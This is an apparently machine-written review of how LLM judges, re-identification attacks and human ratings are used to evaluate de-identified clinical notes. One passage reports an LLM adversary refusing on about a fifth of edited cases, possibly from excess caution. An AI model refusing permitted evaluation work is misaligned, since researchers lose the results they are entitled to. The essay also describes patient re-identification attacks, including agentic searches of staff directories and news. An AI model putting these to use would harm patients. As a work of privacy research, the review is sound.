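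An F1 of 0.936 is a weak guide to re-identification risk because the average is dominated by dates, doctors' names and patients' names, which make up 81% of the marked words in these records. GPT-4o scored 0.97 for patients' names and 1.00 for medical record numbers, but only 0.61 for professions and 0.23 for hospitals. Some of the hospital errors may be wrong labels rather than missed names. If a hospital's name does remain, an attacker knows which catchment to search, which in the example above raises the chance of a correct pick from 1.4% to 28%.

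The annotation scheme also has no category for diseases or unusual events. A system could reach a detection F1 of 1.0 and still leave a rare disease such as granulomatosis with polyangiitis in every record that mentions it. So if a judge gives a record a high risk score after near-perfect detection, the judge may well be right. Detection F1 is a reasonable standard for the judge's technical performance score, but it cannot be used to check whether the risk score is correct.

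### When the judge and the attack disagree

Baroud and colleagues tested the same rewritten notes with both a judge and an attack. For the attack, a language model wrote a short biography of each patient from the original note, covering details such as job, family, habits and criminal history. The researchers trained a classifier to identify each patient from these biographies. The language model then wrote new biographies from the rewritten notes, and the researchers measured how often the classifier identified the right patient.

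In the easier version, the classifier chose among 50 patients, all of whom had notes in the test. In the harder version, it chose among 500 patients, only 50 of whom had notes in the test. On notes with only the direct identifiers removed, it picked the right patient more than 99% of the time in both versions. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time in the easier version and 0.2% in the harder one.

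The table shows results for notes with the strongest noise on indirect identifiers. The versions differ in which model detected the identifiers and whether the remaining words also received some noise.

| Version of the notes | Leaked items, by the judge's count | Identified among 500 | Identified among 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct identifiers removed only | 14.3 | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Indirect identifiers rewritten, standard detector | 2.95 | 8.0% | 26.0% |
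| Indirect identifiers rewritten, alternative detector (DeBERTa) | 1.97 | 21.2% | 33.2% |
| Standard detector, plus light noise on all other words | 4.79 | 2.5% | 11.2% |

Rewriting greatly reduces both the number of leaks the judge counts and how often the attack identifies patients. But the two measures rank the three rewritten versions in exactly opposite order, so the attack identified patients most often in the version where the judge counted the fewest leaks.

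The last row is the hardest to explain as a real difference in leakage. The indirect identifiers receive the same noise as in the second row, and every other word receives some too. The extra noise should not expose more identifiers, yet the judge's count rises by about 60%. The count also rose at the two other noise levels the researchers tried. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may be counting garbled medical phrases as leaks, but this can't be confirmed without explanations for its counts.

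The disagreement also appears in the main experiment, where Baroud and colleagues compared seven rewriting methods at four noise levels. At the strongest level, the rank correlation between the judge's count and the success of the 500-patient attack works out at 0.71, where 1 would mean identical rankings. At the other three levels it is between 0.18 and 0.29. Seven methods are too few for a precise estimate, but these results suggest that the count is a poor basis for choosing between methods.

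The attack also has weaknesses. The biographies come from the notes, so the attacker's knowledge matches the records far better than a neighbour's would. But the attacker knows too little about the patient's health, because the instructions for the biographies exclude medical information. They still allow events such as refusing medication, so an attacker targeting the cardiologist might learn that she stopped a drug but not that she has a rare disease.

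An attack can also fail because the noise causes the attacker's classifier to make a mistake. If a rewrite changes "carpenter" to "passenger", the biography will be wrong and the classifier will fail to identify the patient. A person who knows the patient might ignore the wrong word and recognise them from the rest.

### An editor that wins by misleading the attacker

In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) study attribute inference on three collections of text, including 1,249 patient descriptions from medical exam questions. A language model, which they call the adversary, reads an edited text and answers a multiple-choice question about a person's sex or occupation.

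Their leakage score for each answer is

d = (p − π) / (1 − π), with any negative value set to 0.

Here p is the probability the adversary assigns to the true answer after reading the text, and π is the probability it assigns without the text. Leakage is the increase from π to p as a fraction of the largest possible increase, from π to 1. If π is 0.5 and p is 0.9, the leakage is 0.8. If p stays at 0.5, or drops to 0.05 because the text convinces the adversary of a wrong answer, the leakage is 0.

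The researchers then built an editor to exploit this. It replaces words that reveal sex with their opposites, such as "he" for "she" or "wife" for "husband", where an ordinary editor would redact them. On the exam cases, the adversary became less confident in the true sex for 74% of the people. Swapping gave the lowest average leakage of the eight versions of the text they compared, 0.54 against 0.66 for redacting the same words.

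The swapped text still contains the information, since anyone who knows the rule can reverse it. When the researchers told the adversary about the swap, the average probability it gave to the true sex rose from 0.25 to 0.77. The swapped text also looks the most private of the eight on a more familiar measure, the adversary's plain accuracy, because the adversary is wrong about three-quarters of the time.

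One measure did reveal the problem without the rule. It is how often the adversary, comparing a randomly chosen man and woman, considers the man more likely to be male. This would happen half the time if the text contained no information about sex. With the swapped text it happened 18% of the time, so someone who reversed the adversary's answers would be right 82% of the time. Ranked by distance from 50%, the swapping editor is sixth of the eight.

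Duong and colleagues present the editor as a stress test, and no hospital would release notes with every patient's sex reversed. But many rewriters make milder changes of this kind, replacing real details with plausible false ones. Zhao and colleagues, for example, had a model replace a bypass operation with a different heart procedure. Choosing the replacement at random is safer than using a fixed swap because no rule can undo it, but the score is the same for both. A judge that checks which source details remain in the release would probably miss this difference too, since both methods remove the original words.

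### How much depends on the attacker

Duong and colleagues also measured how often changing the evaluation changes the conclusion about the same texts. For each pair of edited versions, the verdict is either that one leaks less or that the data can't show which one does. They compared the verdicts from three adversaries: GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Qwen model.

Changing the adversary altered 124 of 504 verdicts, about a quarter. In only five of these did the version that had leaked less now leak more. In the other 119, a difference that was clear with one adversary was not clear with another. So an attack test with one adversary is fairly good evidence of which version leaks more, but much weaker evidence that the difference is big enough to matter.

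One of the reversals affects the choice between redacting revealing words and replacing them with neutral ones. On European court judgments, replacement leaked slightly less than redaction when the adversary was GPT-4o-mini or Qwen, and slightly more when it was Llama. These differences were all below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a fourth adversary, replacement leaked more by 0.10. The test therefore does not show which method is more private.

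How an adversary's refusals to answer were scored made more difference. A version of GPT-4.1-mini that reasons before answering refused on about a fifth of the edited exam cases, against 2% of the unedited ones. The researchers' main editor reduced leakage by 0.095 when refusals were left out, and by 0.25 when a refusal was counted as the adversary having learned nothing. Neither convention is obviously wrong, because a refusal may mean that the text hides the answer or that the model is being more cautious than a real attacker would be.

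An adversary can also answer about the wrong person. In the court judgments, the model identified the sex of the first person named almost perfectly, but for everyone else it tended to repeat the first person's sex. The combined average looked like chance. Clinical notes often mention spouses and children, so the same confusion could make a note look safer than it is.

Judges need similar checks. Duong and colleagues used three LLM judges to rate content preservation rather than privacy. They included the unedited input as a control, and two of the three judges failed it. An equivalent control for a privacy judge would be easy to run. The judge should mark every identifier as leaked when the released note is identical to the source, and almost none when the released note is unrelated to it.

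### A case where the judge tracked leakage

The strongest result in favour of a privacy judge comes from Zhao and colleagues, who studied how much a language model reveals after training on medical records and whether a judge could predict this from the records alone.

The researchers generated 5,000 artificial patient records and added 100 more, each containing an invented drug name, such as "Mabsartinib", that appeared in no other patient's record. They included some of these 100 records once and others up to 64 times. Various models then rewrote all the records, and the researchers trained a separate model on each rewritten set. They gave each trained model the start of an original record and measured the probability it assigned to the invented drug name. A high probability meant that the model had memorised the name.

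The judge, GPT-5.6-sol at a high reasoning setting, compared each original record with its rewrite and scored the rewrite's privacy. Across the sets of rewritten records, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with this measure of leakage. The judge therefore ranked the rewriters in nearly the same order as the leakage measure, and using it didn't require training a model.

That is much better than the leak count did in the study by Baroud and colleagues. One possible reason is that GPT-5.6-sol is far more capable than GPT-4o-mini. Another is that the task was easier, because a judge that sees both texts can check directly whether a strange drug name remains. Estimating whether someone could recognise a patient requires knowledge of the world outside the text. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which reason matters most.

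Zhao and colleagues included only rewriters from OpenAI's GPT series in this comparison, to avoid differences in style between model families. The judge is also from OpenAI, and it is unknown whether it would rank a mixture of rewriters equally well. In the same study, the judge succeeded on privacy, but its scores for the quality of the rewrites did not help predict how well the trained models handled unseen records (correlation −0.64).

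A correlation across whole datasets can also hide a high risk to one patient. Almost none of the invented drug names leaked when the best rewriter had instructions to replace distinctive details. But in the group of records that appeared 16 times, one name had a 0.5% chance of appearing each time the model completed the record, while the next most exposed name had a chance of about one in 100 billion. A judge could correctly rank this rewriter first without flagging that one record.

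The leakage measure is also open to some doubt. The researchers tested what the trained model had memorized in a second way, by asking it questions such as which drug a named patient took. The two measures had rank correlations of about 0.85 across all the methods, but among the methods that leaked most, the correlation fell to 0.39 for one trained model and 0.05 for the other. Neither measure shows whether a reader could identify a patient from a released note, because the attacker in these tests already has most of the record and is only trying to learn the missing drug.

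### What each method can establish

Defenders of judges can fairly reply that an attack test is no more objective than a judge, since someone has to choose the attacker, and a weak attacker will make almost any text look safe. The evidence partly supports this. Baroud and colleagues' attacker has information about jobs and families but not diseases, and a quarter of Duong and colleagues' verdicts depended on which model was used as the attacker.

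Unlike a judge's privacy score, a re-identification attack has a right answer, which is the patient's identity. If the attacker names the correct patient more often than chance, the text leaks identifying information. A failed attack is much less informative because the result applies only to that attacker. For a given kind of outside knowledge, the success rate of the best attack so far is therefore a lower bound on the risk. A judge's score can't be treated as a lower or upper bound until someone has compared it with known outcomes.

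The minimum risk established by attack tests tends to rise as attackers improve. In older tests, researchers give the attacker a fixed list of candidates, such as the 500 biographies. An agent, meaning a language model that can run searches and act on the results over many steps, can assemble its own list. In the cardiologist example, it might search staff directories, local news and patients' posts about the disease, ruling out candidates along the way. In the population example, a stranger who previously could not list the matches can now list at least some of them. A hospital cannot recall a text after release, so it should consider the attackers of the next few years as well as today's.

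Agentic attacks are hard to test because a realistic trial on real patients would mean identifying them. Researchers can instead use volunteers or invented people with planted web pages, but volunteers may be unusually visible online, and invented people have only the traces that the researchers thought to create.

Population arithmetic gives a probability for a stated attacker without running an attack, but its accuracy depends on the frequencies used and on the assumption that the details are independent. Granulomatosis with polyangiitis is more common in middle age than in youth, so more women in their fifties would match than the example suggests. For an event such as an injury in a prison riot, there may be no usable frequency, and an attacker could identify the patient immediately from a local newspaper.

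A judge is most useful for the parts of the problem that are in the text. It can check for listed identifiers, point out unusual combinations of details and, once validated against an attack on similar notes, rank different rewrites. To estimate risk, it would need information about who the attacker is, which hospital the notes come from and how many people that hospital serves. It would probably be better still for the judge to list the remaining details and for someone with population figures to estimate the probabilities, since that person can check both the list and the calculation.

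## How far LLM privacy ratings match human ones

Attack tests take a lot of work, so researchers often check a privacy judge against people's ratings instead. LLM judges usually agree with people about whether a text reveals a particular fact, and the more capable ones come close to the average person's view of how private a text seems. There is much less evidence about how well they match people's ratings of re-identification risk, and those ratings may be a poor standard.

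### What 677 people and 13 models rated as private

The main evidence on how private a text seems comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, by Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes. They took 25 texts from each of ten public collections, including tweets, Yelp reviews, work emails and Reddit confessions. Three collections are about health: medical questions from the public, mental health forum posts, and Reddit posts about mental health.

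The participants came from 45 countries, and nearly all were recruited through a paid survey site. Each person rated 20 texts from 1 ("harmless") to 5 ("extremely private"), and more than 50 people rated each text. Thirteen models from 2024 and 2025 rated all 250 texts five times on the same scale, and the researchers averaged each model's five scores for each text.

The human raters disagreed a lot. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Closed models are available only through their developers, and open models are ones anyone can download.

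| Raters | Alpha |
|---|---|
| All 677 people | 0.39 |
| Average pair of people | 0.54 |
| All 13 models | 0.58 |
| Six open models | 0.37 |
| Seven closed models | 0.84 |
| Three OpenAI models | 0.98 |

Model size seems to explain much of the gap between open and closed models. Alpha was 0.83 between the two largest open models and 0.13 between the two smallest.

The 0.39 is a better estimate of how well two people agree than the 0.54 for pairs of people, because it already averages over all the pairs who rated the same text. Each participant rated two of the 25 texts from each collection, so two participants had only about 1.6 texts in common on average, and an alpha calculated from one or two texts means very little.

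Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest that LLMs may be more objective than people when rating privacy, because many pairs of models agree better than pairs of people do. But agreement among models is weak evidence of objectivity, because three models from one company probably learned from similar data and could easily make the same mistakes.

### Why the average person is easier to match

The better models closely matched the average human rating of each text. They matched individual people's ratings much less closely, about as well as people matched each other.

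We would expect this if people share a rough sense of what is private but differ in personal taste. Suppose each rating is a shared level for the text plus the rater's own deviation from it. An alpha of 0.39 means roughly that the shared level accounts for 39% of the variation in ratings. A judge that reproduced the shared level perfectly would then have a correlation of √0.39, or 0.62, with one person's ratings. Averaging the ratings of 55 people shrinks the personal variation from 0.61 to 0.61/55, or about 0.01, so the same judge's correlation with the average would be √(0.39/0.40), or about 0.99.

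So even a perfect judge would match individual raters poorly, and a judge can match the average rating very well while disagreeing with many of the raters. For example, if every rater gives one text a 3, and half of them give another text a 1 while the other half give it a 5, both texts average 3. A judge that rates both texts 3 matches both averages but disagrees with every rater on the second text.

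The average was stable, ranging from 2.2 to 2.4 across continents and from 2.3 to 2.5 across levels of education. Agreement within groups varied more and was lowest among the 51 people with doctorates, whose alpha was 0.22.

### Whether models rate texts as more private than people do

The models chose ratings of 3 and 4 more often than people did, and 1 and 2 less often. Meisenbacher and colleagues conclude that LLMs may tend to overestimate how sensitive a text is. The averages for individual models show that the higher ratings come mostly from the small open models.

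| Average rating | People | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health forum | 3.2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Medical questions | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Reddit mental health posts | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Tweets | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| All 250 texts | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

Five of the seven closed models gave average ratings below the human average of 2.4. The four smallest open models averaged between 2.9 and 3.6. The smallest Llama model's ratings barely varied by topic, and its average for tweets was as high as the human average for mental health forum posts.

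The forum posts are an exception, since 12 of the 13 models rated them as more private than people did and the other matched the human average. GPT-4.1 rated these posts higher than people did and tweets lower, so its ratings separated the topics more sharply than human ratings did. A judge that does this may give a psychiatric note a higher risk score than a surgical one because of its topic, even if both patients are equally easy to trace.

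### Two readings of the same scale

The participants' explanations suggest that they disagreed partly because they used different criteria. Of the 479 who gave an explanation, some said they had looked for names, places and employers. One wrote, "If you cannot identify the person, I always chose harmless". Others judged by topic or by how embarrassed the writer would be, and one of them wrote, "Mental health seemed more private to me".

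The scale can be read as measuring either identifiability or sensitivity. Its description of a 5 mentions highly sensitive information, direct identifiers and text that clearly should not be public. One post in the survey came from a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder who felt guilty about being a burden on her husband. The post contains no names or places, so a rater could reasonably give it a 1 for identifiability or a 5 for sensitivity.

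The models nearly always discussed both sensitivity and identifiability in their explanations, then gave a single rating. Combining the two may be part of why their ratings match the public's average, even though people disagree with one another. Any score that combines the two is also hard to use when deciding whether to release a text.

The survey did not include experts, clinical notes or de-identified text, and it did not test re-identification. For seven of the collections, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the writer's identity or gender from the text, and they used its confidence to choose a varied sample. They report no comparison between that confidence and the ratings, which would have shown whether people's or models' ratings reflect how easy a text is to trace.

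### Psychiatrists rating re-identification risk

*Anonpsy* includes expert ratings of re-identification risk itself. Its method breaks a psychiatric case into a network of symptoms, treatments and events, changes the identifying circumstances, and writes a new narrative from the changed network. The researchers compared this with a plain rewrite by the same language model, which was given careful instructions to disguise the patient and then checked its own work.

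Five board-certified psychiatrists each rated ten cases, for a total of 50 rater-case evaluations. They read each original case first and then its two disguised versions, without knowing which method had produced each one. On the five-point scale, a score of 3 or more means an insider might recognise the patient. A 4 also requires at least one concrete anchor, such as an exact date or a rare event, and a 5 means the text paraphrases the same story with several anchors.

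The plain rewrites averaged 2.80 and the Anonpsy versions 1.54. The psychiatrists' comments explain some of the difference. In one plain rewrite, they recognised the course of treatment, in which antidepressants failed, doctors added clomipramine, and the patient developed sexual side effects. A search for names and places would not flag that text. Two psychiatrists also gave an Anonpsy version a 3 because it kept a diagnosis of Lyme disease, and clinicians often remember a case by its rare diagnosis. The invented cardiologist's granulomatosis with polyangiitis would cause the same problem.

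The researchers also used GPT-5 as a judge. They gave it the original case, told it to act as someone who knew the patient, and had it rate all 90 cases in their collection on the same scale.

| Rater | Cases | Anonpsy version | Plain rewrite | Plain rewrite chosen as closer to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five psychiatrists | 10 | 1.54 | 2.80 | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 90 | 1.66 | 1.99 | 67% |

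GPT-5 and the psychiatrists agree on which method is safer, but the psychiatrists rate the methods 1.26 points apart and GPT-5 only 0.33. On average, the psychiatrists rate the plain rewrites close to "moderate risk", while GPT-5 rates them "minimal risk". A hospital that relied on GPT-5 might release rewrites that psychiatrists would find recognisable.

Some of this difference may come from the choice of cases. GPT-5 rated all 90 cases, so it should be possible to compare its scores directly with the psychiatrists' on the ten cases they rated. But *Anonpsy* reports only averages, so readers can't tell whether GPT-5 and the psychiatrists gave high scores to the same cases.

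The psychiatrists' ratings also have limits. The cases come from a published textbook, and the psychiatrists had just read the originals, so they were judging how much one story resembled another, much as a colleague who remembers the patient would. Their scores provide little evidence of whether a stranger could identify the patient using a search engine.

### Checking for known facts

Judges have an easier task when they only need to decide whether a text reveals a fact they have been given. *MedPriv-Bench* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used such a check to test whether language models reveal private details when answering clinical questions. The researchers took published case reports and planted facts such as homelessness, opioid misuse or a prominent job. They then wrote questions that a model could answer better by using those facts. For each planted fact, the judge decided whether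 the answer implied it.

The judge is RoBERTa, a small model from 2019 that classifies whether one statement follows from another. It is far less capable than a frontier LLM and cannot follow a rubric, so its results are poor evidence of how well a frontier LLM would judge.

The abstract of an early version of the paper reported 85.9% alignment with human experts, but the results gave 81.7% for whole answers. In a revised version, the same judge agreed with people on 75.0% of answers and caught only 58.7% of the leaks they found. People found leaks in nearly half the answers, so a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with them on about 53%.

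Guan and colleagues then retrained the judge to miss fewer leaks. It caught 90.7% of them, but its overall agreement with the raters stayed about the same, at 74.7%, because it also raised more false alarms. Its F1 score of 75.3% implies that roughly a third of its alarms were false according to the raters. The raters were nursing research students who agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.70, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be cases on which people also disagree.

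The retrained judge had looked almost perfect on a different test, with an F1 score of 98.9%. But GPT-5.2 had written the leaking answers for that test under instructions to make each leak "clear enough that an NLI model would detect entailment", so the leaks were designed for this kind of judge to find. Real answers spread information over several sentences or hint at it, which makes leaks harder to detect. Researchers who plant leaks to test a judge should include some that are vague or scattered.

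LLM judges have matched human ratings more closely in studies outside medicine, where the task is also to spot a disclosure. In *MuPPET* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with several participants, the kappa between the judge and the researchers' labels was 0.87 to 0.92 on 103 samples. In *PrivacyBench* (2025), the judge agreed with one human reviewer on 93 of 100 conversations. Both studies counted a secret as leaked only if its core details were revealed completely and explicitly. This strict rule makes agreement easier, and it excludes the partial clues that matter most in a clinical note.

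The direction of the errors also varies, so researchers can't assume that a privacy judge errs on the side of caution. The *PrivacyBench* judge sometimes flagged hints that the reviewer had not. In *CI-Work* (2026), which tests AI agents on office tasks, the judge matched the human consensus 88% of the time, but 38 of its 43 errors were missed uses of sensitive information.

Agreement is somewhat lower when LLM judges rate how specific a disclosure is. In *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026), judges disagreed with people on about one output in six, usually by one level of detail. According to the paper, its measures do not capture the risk of re-identifying a person.

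A prompt can cover that risk explicitly. The judge in *Need to Know*, for example, has a category for clues that are harmless separately but together point to a small group of people. None of the agreement figures from these disclosure checks shows whether a judge can recognise such a combination.

### Disguised medical searches

In *Comparing LLMs and Traditional Privacy Measures to Evaluate Query Obfuscation Approaches*, De Faveri, Faggioli and Ferro had two open models assess 50 medical search queries that software had disguised by adding random noise to the words. For example, "Does legionella pneumophila cause pneumonia" became "Accomplish legionella pneumophila irreparable pneumonia". The models scored how much of the original each disguised query revealed, on a scale from 0 to 1. This example received 0.85.

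No people rated the queries. The researchers compared the models' scores with cosine similarity, which measures how close two texts are in meaning according to a smaller language model. The correlations were high, between 0.74 and 0.89, but they mainly show that the models followed the prompt, which had told them to consider similarity in wording and meaning.

De Faveri and colleagues also give an example of why cosine similarity is a poor measure of privacy. They compare "Mr. Doe was born in 1985 and lives in LA" with a version that describes "John D., in his 40s" as living in Los Angeles. The similarity is only 0.56, which suggests that the second version hides much of the information, but it reveals nearly as much as the first. They leave a comparison with human judgements to future work.

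### Identifiers that the human standard missed

Human labels can be wrong even for a task as concrete as marking identifiers. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested de-identification on 100 notes from the cancer service of Texas Children's Hospital. Three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers and taken difficult cases to an oncologist and regulatory staff.

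The language models removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, which the usual scoring rules count as false alarms. A domain expert reviewed 49 of them and found that all were real identifiers, including abbreviations for the hospital such as "TCH", building names and operating room codes. Purpose-built software had trouble with such local terms, and so did the language models until the prompt included the relevant categories.

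Palacios and colleagues then marked the confirmed terms wherever they occurred in ten of the notes. This added 227 identifiers to the 1,531 that the annotators had found, so the annotators had missed at least 13% of the identifiers in those notes. The rate is probably lower in the other notes, because the researchers picked the ten where models and annotators disagreed most. The 13% is a minimum because the researchers looked only for terms that a model had flagged, which leaves out anything that both the models and the annotators missed.

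Correcting the annotation lowered the standard prompt's measured recall on the ten notes from 97% to 85%, although the de-identification itself had not changed. A prompt that named the hospital's local identifiers reached 98% on the corrected annotation, but had scored lower than the standard prompt on the original.

Scoring a privacy judge against the original annotation would penalize these correct detections, so researchers should have someone review a sample of the disagreements before counting them as errors.

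### Who is an expert on privacy

Ratings from members of the public are a reasonable reference for privacy sensitivity, because sensitivity depends on how people feel about the content. Patients' ratings would probably be better for medical text. But re-identification risk is partly factual, and few people have all the knowledge needed to estimate it.

A clinician knows which diagnoses and courses of treatment are unusual and what a colleague would remember, but often doesn't know what an attacker could find in public sources. Palacios and colleagues cite another of Latanya Sweeney's linkage attacks, on hospital discharge data from Washington State that contained no patient names or addresses. Sweeney used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records. A privacy specialist would think of the newspapers, but might not realise that a sequence of drugs makes a case memorable.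 Hospital staff know what "TCH" stands for, but may be too used to it to see it as identifying.

A panel rating re-identification risk should probably include a clinician from the relevant specialty, someone who has carried out linkage attacks, and someone who knows the hospital's records. Each should rate the risk from the same stated attacker.

A limited search in December 2026 found no study that compares a frontier LLM judge with privacy specialists on medical text, though one may exist. The closest match was *Automated Generation of Accurate Privacy Captions From Android Source Code* (2026), in which privacy experts and three LLM judges assessed descriptions of how apps handle personal data. That task requires reading code and knowing privacy terms, so close agreement on it would not show that an LLM judge can tell which patients are recognisable.

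## Clinical fidelity and the errors a judge misses

Judging clinical fidelity is easier than judging privacy in one respect, because the judge can be given the source text to check against and does not have to estimate what an attacker knows. But LLM judges are much better at detecting wrong or invented statements than at detecting missing facts. This weakness matters more here than in most uses of a judge, because de-identification works largely by removing information.

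### Kinds of fidelity error

An omission leaves out a fact in the source. An alteration keeps the fact but changes part of it, such as the dose, the timing, the doctor's certainty, or whether the patient had the problem at all (negation). An invention adds something that isn't in the source. A contradiction is any statement that cannot be true if the source is true, and only some alterations are contradictions.

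The first two errors in the table are in the released text about the invented cardiologist. A rewrite of the same note could easily introduce the others.

| Error | Source | Released text | Contradicts the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | No penicillin allergy | Nothing about allergies | No |
| Partial omission | Bleeding after stopping azathioprine | Bleeding after "a treatment change" | No |
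| Altered dose | Stopped azathioprine | Halved her azathioprine | Yes |
| Altered negation | No penicillin allergy | Penicillin allergy | Yes |
| Altered timing | Stopped the drug, then coughed up blood | Coughed up blood, then stopped the drug | Yes |
| Altered certainty | Has granulomatosis with polyangiitis | Possible granulomatosis with polyangiitis | No |
| Invention | No scan mentioned | A chest scan showed new nodules | No |

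A judge that looks only for contradictions would pass four of these seven errors, including both of the real ones.

None of the errors makes the text less fluent. "Pt stopped aza, then haemoptysis" is clumsy but faithful, while every wording in the right half of the table could appear in a well-written note. Language models write smoothly whether or not the facts are right, so a judge that treats smooth prose as a sign of accuracy will overrate rewritten notes.

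Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, graded facts by clinical importance on a three-level scale. A fact is critical if losing or changing it could plausibly change diagnosis, urgency or treatment. It is supporting if losing it weakens the record but probably would not change immediate care, and peripheral if losing it has no real effect on the record or immediate care. The cardiologist's allergy status and her stopping azathioprine would probably be critical, and her job peripheral.

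Judges need these definitions in writing. When two frontier models graded importance without them, their kappa was 0.18. Two models using the written scale reached 0.66, but they were a different pair grading different facts, so the scale may not explain the whole improvement.

### A single score and a fact-by-fact check

The simplest fidelity judge compares the released text with the source and gives it one overall score, for example from 0 to 10, for faithfulness and completeness. Researchers then flag any text that scores at or below a threshold, such as 7. The cardiologist's released text might well get an 8 or 9 because the source supports every statement in it, and nobody could tell from the score that the allergy line is missing.

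The alternative is to check atomic facts, meaning single statements that a reader can verify separately. It takes more steps:

1. A model reads only the source and lists its facts.
2. A second pass removes duplicates and grades each fact's importance.
3. A model reads the released text with the list and decides whether each fact is present, partly present or absent.
4. A rule turns these verdicts into a score or a flag.

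For the cardiologist, the list has four clinical facts: the disease, coughing up blood, stopping azathioprine beforehand, and having no penicillin allergy. The rewrite keeps the first two, keeps part of the third and omits the fourth. Counting a partial fact as half gives 2.5 out of 4, or 63%. The list would also contain her age, job and town, which the rewriter blurred or removed on purpose. If these count as ordinary facts, the score falls to 50% and the rewriter is penalised for protecting her privacy. Someone therefore has to mark which facts the rewriter may blur or remove.

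This check uses a list drawn from the source, so it cannot find details invented in the released text. If the released text adds a chest scan that isn't in the source, no item on the list refers to it. Finding such additions requires a second list, drawn from the released text and checked against the source.

### What de-identification software removes by mistake

*Not What the Doctor Ordered* measured the clinical damage in 2,000 hospital discharge summaries and 204 letters referring patients to rheumatologists. For three systems on each collection, the researchers sampled 500 words that the software had removed or changed even though they were not identifiers it was supposed to remove. A computer scientist and a physician decided whether each edit changed clinically relevant information. Physicians then rated a change as high severity if it could affect diagnosis or management.

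| Texts | System | Clinically relevant, of 500 | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral letters | Deidentify (modified) | 22 | 15 |
| Referral letters | ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 14 | 10 |
| Referral letters | Llama 3.3 | 89 | 67 |
| Discharge summaries | Deidentify | 444 | 387 |
| Discharge summaries | ClinicalBERT | 263 | 218 |
| Discharge summaries | Llama 3.3 | 252 | 195 |

Between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the clinically relevant changes were serious. Llama 3.3, the only LLM in the table, probably did the least clinical damage to the referral letters, even though its sampled mistaken removals were the most likely to be clinically relevant. It made 2,404 mistaken removals in the letters, against 18,485 for Deidentify and 29,609 for ClinicalBERT with Presidio. Applying the sampled rates to those totals gives roughly 430 clinically relevant losses for Llama and more than 800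 for each of the others.

The usual measures for de-identification software don't reveal this kind of damage. Wrongly removing "the," for example, lowers precision as much as wrongly removing a drug name. An earlier group of researchers proposed a metric based on ICD-10 codes, the standard codes for diagnoses. A small language model predicts the codes from the text before and after de-identification, and the score is the number of codes in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

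The code metric misses any loss that doesn't change the diagnoses. The cardiologist's released text would probably score close to 100%, because it still mentions both the disease and the coughing up of blood. Removing the allergy line or the drug name would not change a code.

The researchers proposed an LLM judge instead. It lines up the two versions of a note, splits them into chunks of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and uses Llama 3.3 to check whether each chunk has lost or changed anything clinically meaningful. They compared both metrics with hand labels on ten notes from each collection. On the referral letters, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the share of the note that was clinically intact. The code metric's correlation was −0.34, so it tended to give higher scores to notes that had lost more. On the discharge summaries, the correlations were 0.40 for the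 judge and 0.04 for the code metric. The samples were small, but the code metric clearly did not track the loss.

The LLM judge was still poor at finding individual changes. On the letters the researchers used to tune its prompt, it found 54% to 71% of the chunks with a clinical change, depending on which system had de-identified the letters. On discharge summaries de-identified by Llama, it found eight of ten changes but also raised 64 false alarms. A judge that makes errors like these can still correlate well with whole-note averages.

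Two design features limit the judge's use for rewritten text. The prompt counts any change to the patient's age as clinical, so replacing an exact age with "in her fifties" would be a fidelity error. The judge also compares matching chunks, which works when software masks a few words but not when a model has rewritten the whole note in a different order.

### Judges that notice what is there

Fox and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether judges can find omissions in the output of AI scribes, software that turns a recorded consultation into a clinical note. The judge compares the note with a transcript of the consultation. The consultations were acted or invented.

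A model listed the facts in each transcript, and the researchers repaired a reference note until it contained them. They then made copies with one error each. The main test had 293 notes with one fact removed, 202 with something added or altered, and 112 clean notes for comparison.

Facts were hard to remove completely because about a third of them appeared in more than one place in the note, and 44% of attempts at complete removal failed the researchers' checks. The researchers therefore labelled each omission by whether the note still contained none of the fact, a fragment of it, or a full restatement elsewhere.

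The main judge was GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off. The researchers tried eight simple prompt designs, which differed in whether the judge checked completeness as well as accuracy, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times. For each pair of notes, they recorded whether the judge scored the flawed note below the clean version. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

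| Judge | Added or altered content | Omitted content |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simple designs, GPT-5.4 | 0.79–0.94 | 0.50–0.63 |
| Two of those designs, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.95–0.96 | 0.55–0.68 |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| One prompt that lists facts first, with reasoning on | 0.98 | 0.67 |

Both models show the same gap when they judge the note as a whole. A hospital would not have an error-free version of the note to compare with, and results on single notes are worse. The GPT-5.4 design that flagged the most omissions flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean notes. The best of the scored designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean notes, a difference that could easily be noise.

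Gemini did better on single notes, catching 20% of the omissions and flagging 2% of the clean notes. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may catch more.

A model can miss an omission even when it reads both texts. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models an original document and an edited copy and asked what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and computer code. Three models found inserted lines almost perfectly in poems and fairly well in code, but their scores for deleted lines were 56.9% lower on average. The suggested explanation is that attention, the mechanism by which a language model picks out the relevant parts of its input, can locate an inserted line but has nothing to locate when a line is deleted.

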